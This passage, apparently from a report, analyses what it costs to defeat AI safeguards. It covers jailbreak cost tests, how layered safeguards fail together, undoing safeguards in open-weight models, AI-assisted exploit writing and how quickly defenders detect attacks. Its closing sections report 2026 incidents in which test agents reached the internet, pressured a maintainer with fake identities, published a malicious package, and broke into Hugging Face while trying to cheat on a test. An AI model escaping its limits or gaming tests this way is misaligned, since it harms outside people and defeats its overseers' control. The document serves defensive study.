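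The floor is also an expected cost, so a lucky attacker can spend less. If three in 1,000 candidates work, someone who tries 100 at random has about a 26% chance of finding one.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The automatic grader missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. These rates come from 600 responses that five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled by hand, with colleagues rechecking every label that differed from the grader's. If the grader missed the same share of every candidate's successes, a candidate would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

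The grader did worst in biology, where it missed a third of the true jailbreaks. At that rate, a candidate that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average and fail the test. The misses can't have been spread so evenly, because ten of the expert's candidates passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The rate may also be lower for the strongest candidates, since much of the hand-labelled sample contained equal numbers of responses that the grader had passed and failed. Even so, the grader's misses could explain some of the empty biology cells.

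Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's misses don't affect the ranking, because it missed similar shares for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). This is convincing for those two models, but the 200 responses they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no true jailbreaks, so the share the grader would miss on such models is unknown.

The pool also left out adaptive attackers, so every candidate was fixed in advance. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods, which cost too much to run across so many candidates and requests, can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best.

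Of the expert's 500 candidates, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Someone picking from that set would expect to try one or two candidates before finding a universal jailbreak for Grok and about two for Gemini, compared with 16 and 56 from the random set. The expert didn't tailor the choices to any model, so a specialist who did might do better. The expert found nothing against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence of their strength against fixed attacks than the random search alone.

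FAR.AI's prices cover only queries, not the work of building its tools. Suppose that building such a toolkit takes one engineer 300 hours at $100 an hour. The first attacker then pays $30,000 plus $58 for a universal jailbreak, and anyone who receives a copy of the toolkit pays $58. FAR.AI warns that its figures are not a market price. The Institute's hours include an expert's labour but not queries, computing or earlier work on tools.

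Neither measure shows by itself how useful the answers would be. Timm and colleagues checked that an answer was specific and relevant, but not that it was correct. OpenAI tested usefulness more directly on GPT-5.6 Sol with a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10% of tasks. It succeeded on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Dividing the attacker's total spending by the number of completed tasks would give a more useful price than dividing it by the number of jailbreaks.

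The measured cost also depends on the test settings. Timm and colleagues varied how many requests the attacker uses to screen a candidate and how strict the screen is. The median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini. At every setting, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini was second, and the other two stayed at the floor. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

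### Two tests of the same models

The two kinds of test produced very different results on the same models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model with its random or expert candidates. The Institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and often only hours to break GPT-5.6's. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert labour would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's cost floor for GPT-5.6 Sol.

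The two tests' results can both be right. The Institute's experts adapted their attacks and could see inside the safeguards of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks they reported. FAR.AI tried fixed attacks on models already on sale. But the comparison shows that a buyer could be badly wrong to read "more than $14.2k" as the least any attacker would have to spend.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and the Institute's experts still found them in every round.

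FAR.AI's clean result for Claude Fable 5 describes a repaired version of the model. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted the model shortly after its release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, after the jailbreak had been addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its result does not measure what the June attack would have cost to find.

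The measurements are good enough to expose weak safeguards. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against fixed attacks at low cost, and most of the likely errors, such as missed jailbreaks and the absence of adaptive attackers, make their safeguards look stronger than they are. Treating the attack tools as free makes the safeguards look weaker than they are against an attacker who would have to build the tools, but not against one who already has them. For the strongest safeguards, the best available figures are the Institute's hours, which are upper bounds on the time a very skilled team with unusual access would need.

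### Whether another layer adds to the cost

Developers often respond to a successful attack by adding another layer, which raises the attack cost less if the layers tend to fail together. If two layers let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 10%, an attacker needs about ten attempts on average to beat one layer and about 100 to beat two uncorrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks pass both and the attacker needs about 18.

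Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, pointed out that people who recommend layering safeguards usually assume that safeguards that work differently fail on different inputs, and that nobody had measured this for any pair of language-model safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated the experiment on Llama 2. The safeguards included filters on the prompt's text, classifiers that read the model's activations, and a *guard model*, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. An automated attacker then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting to each safeguard in turn.

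The attacks succeeded 74% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguard. The guard model cut this to 3%, and a safeguard that compares the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt cut it to 65%. Each of the other five left the success rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the unprotected model. Most of the seven layers therefore added almost nothing to the attack cost, regardless of how correlated they were.

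To test whether the safeguards failed together, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the correlation between two separate attacks on the unprotected model as a baseline. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so even these attacks succeed on many of the same requests. Their correlation was 0.62. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest value was 0.026 above the baseline, well within the margin of error.

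Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore found no evidence that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond the fact that some requests get past safeguards more easily than others. They caution that this doesn't make the safeguards independent. A request that gets past one still has a good chance of getting past another, and whether the reason lies in the safeguards or the request makes little difference to the attacker's budget.

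In this comparison, the attacker could also write a new prompt for each safeguard. The results therefore show whether the safeguards fail on the same requests, but not whether a single prompt can get past all of them at once, as an attack on a real service must. The wording that fools one filter may be what another filter detects, in which case a single attack on all the layers could cost more than the separate attacks combined. A tester has to attack the assembled system to find out.

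When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the assembled system, it let through more attacks than they had predicted from testing its parts, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. A developer who multiplied the parts' separate failure rates would have overestimated the protection and underestimated how often the system refused honest users.

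The strength of each layer also depended on the attacker. One text filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. The guard model let through only 3% of the original attacks, but 19% of those from a different automated attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who tested only the attack with the larger search budget would have greatly overestimated the guard model's strength.

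Both target models are small and old, and commercial safeguards are better than most of the seven in the experiment, so the exact correlations probably don't apply to a service such as ChatGPT. OpenAI tries to make its layers fail differently by training GPT-5.6's refusals of biological requests separately from the classifiers that monitor the model. But its own figures suggest that two checks can still miss many of the same cases. On a set of difficult cyber examples, its monitoring missed 25.1% when checking prompts, 20.2% when checking the model's output, and 19.4% overall. If the overall figure counts the cases that both checks missed, independent checks would have missed only about 5%. For biology, the overall figure was 5.2%, while independent checks would have missed about 1.3%.

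These two checks belong to one monitoring system, so some overlap is expected, and OpenAI deliberately chose hard examples. Still, the cyber figures show how little a second check may add. To measure how much a layer adds to the attack cost, a developer can give equally skilled red teams the whole system with and without that layer, let them adapt to each version, and compare how long they take.

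## Does attack cost stay high once attackers use AI and share methods?

A red team can attack a system with and without a given layer to measure how much the layer adds to the attack cost of a single break-in. That cost is much lower for anyone who copies a successful method, and a capable AI model may also lower the cost of finding a new one. A measured attack cost can therefore become outdated even if the safeguard doesn't change.

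### The first break and every later use

The *first-break cost* is what somebody spends to defeat a safeguard for the first time. The *repeat cost* is what each use of the method costs after that. If the first break costs F, each use costs r, and n attackers use the method, they spend on average

F/n + r

In the earlier example, a specialist broke the chatbot Birch with $20,000 worth of labour. Suppose the specialist posts the method online and each use costs $5 in queries.

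| Attackers who use the method | Average cost per attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20,005 |
| 10 | $2,005 |
| 1,000 | $25 |
| 100,000 | $5.20 |

The cost falls more suddenly than the average suggests. Once the specialist has spent the $20,000, every later attacker pays $5. A developer can count on the $20,000 cost to keep out people with small budgets only until somebody publishes the method.

Patching limits the damage. If ten people a day pick up the method and the developer blocks it after two days, 20 people will have used it, at an average cost of $1,005. If the developer takes 100 days, 1,000 people will have used it, at an average cost of $25. The next attacker then has to find a new method, perhaps for another $20,000, unless the patch is so poor that a small change to the wording may make the old method work again for a few dollars.

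Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, expects attackers to avoid sharing their methods too widely, because defenders could listen in, learn which defences no longer work and repair them. A jailbreak that spreads through a public forum will probably reach the developer too, so keeping it secret may make it last longer, though fewer people can then use it.

### Copies that nobody can patch

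On a hosted model, a retrained classifier protects against all users as soon as the developer deploys it. But nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so attackers who share a way around its safeguards lose nothing if the developer finds out.

Attackers freely share models with the safeguards removed. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that people had retrained specifically to remove their safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, have appeared since its release. Someone who wants an unprotected model doesn't need to know how to remove a safeguard, because repeating the attack takes only a download.

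Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that the retrained version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This is a sensible way to judge an open-weight release because it measures what attackers could do once they have defeated the safeguards.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why that matters. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that UK and US government testers found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Its limited skill was a better protection, as it failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser component, while the most capable comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. But that protection may not last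 long. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones and calls their growing cyber abilities "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### What it costs to undo a safeguard in open weights

*Tamper resistance* is the amount of work it takes an attacker to undo a safeguard by altering the model. The usual method is *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training. A few hundred steps can undo refusal training at negligible cost, because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. If the developer removed the dangerous material from the training data beforehand, the attacker has to teach the model what it never learned, which takes much longer.

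Undoing this kind of filtering is still cheap on the models that researchers have tested. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, it took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at less than $100.

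Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. They trained models of several sizes without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing data until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. Fine-tuning the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. At the same prices, it cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and less than $2 for one with 150 million.

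These prices exclude the work of finding suitable data. That is reasonable for proteins, because most of the data is public, but collecting good training data on another subject might cost far more than the computing. The test also measured how well the models made predictions about viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to do harm.

Developers can make dangerous knowledge harder to restore than it would be if they only filtered the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. On a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million when the data had only been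 filtered. That ratio grew from about 3 on their smallest model to about 20 on this one. The method caused little loss of general ability.

The attack costs very little even after a twentyfold increase. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so at Maiwald and colleagues' prices, fine-tuning this model on 2.09 million tokens would cost about four cents. The attacker might need to spend more, because even after a much longer attack, the model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one. But several hundred times as much fine-tuning would still cost only tens of dollars.

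Much larger models may be much harder to restore. The cost Maiwald and colleagues reported rose three to six times from the 650-million-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model, roughly in proportion to size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that filtered language models resist fine-tuning more strongly as they grow. If the cost kept rising in proportion, restoring a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost between $47,000 and $79,000. That figure is a guess, since it extrapolates across a thousandfold difference in size and from proteins to language, but it suggests that filtering could become a real obstacle for an individual, though not for a government.

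However, tamper resistance raises only the cost of the first break. Once one group has paid $79,000 to restore a model, it can post the new weights for anyone to download.

The cost of training a new model also limits tamper resistance. If an attacker could train an equally capable model from scratch for $10 million, no safeguard could force them to spend more than that restoring the existing one. The true limit is probably much lower, because fine-tuning only has to teach the model the missing material. The limit also falls as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training an equivalent model drops by a factor of four each year, $10 million becomes about $156,000 after three years. Even an ideal safeguard in open weights would therefore only delay attackers while other defences are put in place.

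Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its next commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4, 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but an attacker might barely notice. If the scores were the chance of success on each independent attempt, the average number of attempts needed would rise from 1.10 to 1.23. The filtered model also did better than its predecessor, so attackers who switched to it would still gain.

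Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. Filtering may well have served that aim, which concerns how capable the best open model is. The test is much weaker evidence of a high attack cost, because it compared the two versions as built and did not include fine-tuning the filtered one to restore the missing skill.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

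AI models can also lower the first-break cost by doing the attacker's work. The best-documented prices come from software hacking rather than jailbreaks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used that model to search for unknown flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total.

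The run that found the flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against reporting that AI can now break OpenBSD for that amount. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so an attacker would have to pay for the failed runs too.

The right cost figure depends on what the attacker wants. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost at most $500, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can use any of them. An attacker who needs a flaw as serious as the best one can expect to pay closer to $20,000, though that estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single success. The $50 figure better reflects what the search would cost someone who already knew where to look, so it is closer to a repeat cost than to a first-break cost.

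An attacker who finds a flaw still needs a working exploit for it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The exploits worked against a test program that imitated part of the browser without its sandbox or some of its other defences, so they would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. The comparison between the models is fair because both faced the same test, but the results don't show how much it would cost to attack Firefox itself.

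Harder tests support the finding. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours on each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The main test again switched off some security features. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, with the relevant sandbox in place, Mythos Preview gained full control of the targeted process in 21 cases and Opus 4.6 in none.

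These results come from the company that made the model, but an outside review reached largely the same conclusion about exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

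However, the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The gain in finding flaws is therefore probably real but smaller than the surge in reports suggests. The improvement in writing exploits may matter more for attack cost, because this work used to take experts weeks.

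### Friction and hard barriers

Many defences work by making an attack tedious. An attacker may have to try thousands of variations, read through old code, or repeat a delicate step until it works, and most people give up. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to get through this work quickly when someone runs many copies at once. They warn that defences "whose security value comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker.

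In their tests on Linux, Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of the operating system that an attacker could trigger from another machine. The system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It did much better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to take full control.

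One of the defences that Carlini and colleagues count as a hard barrier places the system's code and data at random locations in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. The model got past it in some of the local attacks by using a separate flaw to discover the locations. A hard barrier can therefore be beaten, but patience alone isn't enough, because the attacker also needs another flaw. On the cost-and-time view, this is still a good defence, but the defender has to measure it by how rare the extra flaw is rather than by how tedious the attack would be.

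AI safeguards rely heavily on making attacks laborious, and automated searches for jailbreaks have already beaten strongly defended systems. In the Birch example, the $20,000 first-break cost was entirely labour. If an AI agent could do the specialist's five weeks of work for $500 of computing, the labour would no longer deter many people. The attacker would still need a new identity and payment card after each ban. Controls that require something other than effort, such as identity checks, should therefore stay effective longer than filters that an attacker can defeat by trying enough wordings, and fixed limits on an agent's network access should last longer still.

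A developer can also measure how much AI helps attackers by giving a red team the best available AI tools and seeing how much faster it gets past the safeguards. The test needs repeating often because AI tools are improving quickly. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump. These estimates are for hacking, and skill at jailbreaking may grow at a different rate, but a year-old figure for attack cost probably reflects a weaker attacker than today's.

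### Attacker scarcity

A small company, such as a software firm with 50 employees, can survive with mediocre defences because skilled attackers have more valuable targets. Sophisticated attacks need rare expertise, and the few people who have it can pursue only a few targets at a time. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this *attacker scarcity* in *Offense at Scale* and argues that most security plans depend on it.

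Even if AI can't carry out a whole attack alone, it can let one person attack many more targets by speeding up the steps that used to need a specialist. Suppose an intrusion costs $50,000, mostly in expert labour, and has a 20% chance of success. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, it pays only if the prize is worth more than $250,000. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000 and the chance of success stays the same, any prize above $10,000 is worth the attempt, so small firms become targets.

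Irregular thinks the gains favour attackers, who can choose the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. It also expects more alerts than reviewers can handle. Both claims are plausible, but Irregular's evidence is models' results on test tasks, which don't show how many attackers will appear or whom they will target.

Evidence on whether expertise still limits attackers is mixed. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend more on how well people direct and check the models than on fully autonomous hacking. The two accounts are consistent if the models help most with self-contained technical problems, since an attack on a real organisation also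 involves choosing a target, staying hidden and using whatever the attacker finds.

Few tests have checked whether AI can carry out an attack without being detected. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, a job that would take human experts about 20 hours. But CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* reported that an earlier round of tests on these simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute said it could not tell from those tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

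The scarcity of hacking skill never protected defenders equally against every attacker. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years, and that AI mainly makes them cheaper. A defender who already planned for hostile states has less to revise than one who assumed that only states could mount such attacks. Criminals have begun to catch up. Vicens's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* reports that in May 2026 Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

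### How many defences stop a million attacks

If the number of attackers grows, defenders need to know how much more protection to buy. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, presented a mathematical answer at the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS). Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one method, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn asked what would happen if AI made every attempt different.

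Suppose a system has *n* defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability *p*. An attack succeeds only if all of them fail, so the chance that at least one of *N* attacks succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

If each defence fails 43% of the time, ten of them keep the chance of a breach at about one in 1,000 against five attacks, and 25 do the same against a million. Two and a half times as many defences can offset 200,000 times as many attacks because each added defence multiplies the attacker's difficulty. This is the most encouraging result for the cost-and-time view, since it implies that defenders can keep up with enormous growth in attacks with modest improvements.

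The result depends on the defences failing independently. If one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness common to all of them, 1,000 attacks have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, however many defences there are. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is a reason not to assume that layered AI safeguards fail independently.

Lohn also considered defences that only delay the attacker, giving the defender time to notice the attack. If detections arrive at rate λ and each defence takes time τ to beat, the chance of getting past *n* defences unseen is e^(−λτ*n*). When AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, λτ doesn't change, although attackers can make more attempts. When only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ halves, and the defender needs twice as many defences to keep the same chance of stopping an attack. If a defender with ten defences adds none while λτ falls from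 1 to 0.5, each attack's chance of success rises from about one in 22,000 to one in 150.

In Lohn's third version, attackers learn. Once an attacker has beaten a defence, it stays beaten for that attacker until the defender notices the campaign and repairs everything. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes an attacker about 20 attempts to beat, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. Lohn calculates a less than 5% chance that any attacker gets through. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts each requires or the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in 100 million.

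These figures are too optimistic, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of attempts. Some attackers will be lucky and need far fewer. At each defence, an attacker has a 5% chance per attempt of breaking through and about the same chance of being noticed, so the chance of breaking through before being noticed is about 51%. The chance of doing so at 15 defences in a row is about one in 22,400. With 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

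The correction doesn't change Lohn's main conclusion that a defender can offset a huge number of attackers with a moderate number of extra defences. Raising the number of defences from 15 to 22 would bring the chance of a breach below 5%, and 30 would bring it to about one in 5,000. But someone who had built exactly the system in the example would almost certainly suffer a breach.

The model doesn't account for attackers sharing methods, which would help them, or for the defender catching one attacker and then fixing the weakness against all of them, which would help the defender. Which effect matters more depends on whether attackers share a new method faster than the defender fixes the weakness it exploits.

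### Repairs that work against every attacker

Defenders can use the same AI tools, and in one respect they benefit more, because a defender who finds a flaw first can remove it for everyone. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each costs $500 to find. An attacker needs only one, for $500, while the defender has to spend $50,000 to find them all. But the defender only has to spend that once, and every later attacker then has to look for flaws that are harder to find.

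The curl result suggests that this can work. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools, and there was little left for the more powerful model to find. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, after a difficult transition.

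The transition could be long, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. When Anthropic published its results in April, the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One researcher with early access to the model told Vicens that for months or years AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations concluded that attackers would gain more in the near term because of the limits of patching.

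A patch can help attackers for a while because it reveals the flaw it fixes, which they can then exploit against anyone who hasn't installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of known Linux flaws. It chose 40 to attack and produced working exploits for more than half. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled people used to need days or weeks to write such an exploit, so a company that installs updates once a month has lost much of the delay that protected it.

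The developer of a hosted AI model avoids this problem because it can install a new safeguard on its own servers without waiting for customers. But training a classifier on one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. The attack cost of a hosted model therefore stays high only if the developer learns of new jailbreaks before many people use them and blocks enough variants that the next attacker has to start again.

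## Can defenders detect and stop attacks in time?

A developer can look for a new jailbreak before or after the model's answer reaches the user. A *blocking check* makes the system wait for its result before an answer or action takes effect. *After-the-fact review* examines records of past answers and actions, so it can only stop later ones.

Under Schwartau's rule, the defender wins if the protection time (P) is longer than the detection time (D) and response time (R) combined, or P > D + R. A blocking check meets this condition for every attack it recognises, because the attack can't proceed until the check has finished, but it doesn't stop attacks it fails to recognise. A reviewer can recognise an attack and still be too late to stop it.

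### Which harms each can prevent

If a single answer or payment causes the harm, only a blocking check can prevent it. Review is useful against slower attacks, such as a weapons project that needs weeks of advice or an intruder who spends days exploring a network. Review can also limit the harm from some quick thefts, because the owner can make the stolen thing useless afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI warned Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had taken some Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

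Suppose a blocking check stops 90% of attacks and reviewers catch half of the rest in time. Then 5% succeed. If each attack does its damage in one answer, the reviewers are always too late, and 10% succeed no matter how good the reviewers' judgement is.

Developers sometimes deliberately turn off blocking checks. A test of hacking ability is of little use if a classifier blocks the model's attempts, so testers often remove the classifiers and rely on isolation and monitoring. Several of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened in such tests.

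### How fast intruders move in ordinary networks

Two security companies publish yearly figures on break-ins. Both sell protection against intruders, so they have a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but they also see far more break-ins than any single victim does.

Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients, measures *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median for its 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

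These figures cover only the cases Mandiant worked on. They leave out intruders nobody has found yet, which lowers the median dwell time. They may also leave out companies that catch an intruder within minutes and never call Mandiant, which would raise it. A short dwell time can also mean that the attackers finished quickly and revealed themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victims learned of the break-in from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. Across all cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024.

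CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intrusions, measures *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal break-ins in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. If a few slow intruders raised the 2025 average, as often happens with times, more than half of breakouts took less than 29 minutes.

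Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The two figures describe different sets of break-ins, and one is a median while the other is an average, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Reaching a second machine is only one step in most attacks, so an intruder who does so in half an hour may still need days to find anything valuable. But SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes an intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes of entry.

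Criminal groups have also sped up by working together. One group breaks into a network and hands its access to another, which does the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that once had a working day to deal with a minor infection may now have only seconds, so Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, advises treating routine malware alerts as critical.

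Slow intruders can stay hidden until the logs that would show how they got in have been deleted. Intruders using one particular tool went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. An AI developer that relies on after-the-fact review needs to keep its records for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

Mandiant attributes most of the breaches of 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not think AI directly caused any of them. Its figures are a fair guide to how long someone trying to steal a model's weights might go unnoticed. They are of little use for judging how long a chatbot user with a jailbreak might go unnoticed, because that user never enters the developer's network.

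### Three days to notice, an hour to stop

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer.

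This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection (D) therefore took about three days and response (R) at most an hour. An instant response would have shortened the total time by little more than 1%, while an alert after one day would have cut it by about two-thirds.

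A human maintainer, rather than AISI's quick response, saved the open-source project by noticing the malicious code and refusing it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

General monitoring of AISI's systems picked up the traffic and raised the alert after the event. Monitoring the test as it ran might have flagged or blocked the agents sooner, but AISI had no system built to do this. It is now adding one and tightening its controls on internet access. AISI also concedes that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

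Anthropic took much longer to notice similar behaviour. On 23 July 2026, it began reviewing transcripts of its own cyber evaluations, found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all the evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so D was at least 12 weeks, while R was less than a day. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found six affected.

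In one of them, a model published a malicious software package. The package stayed public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Even with an alert at the moment of publication, a team as fast as AISI's might have been too late for some of those systems. Preventing that harm would have required a check that could block publishing, or a network that gave the model no way to publish.

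### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was also testing hacking skills in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet, and it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report on the incident.

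| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes the compromised internal service offline. |
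| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
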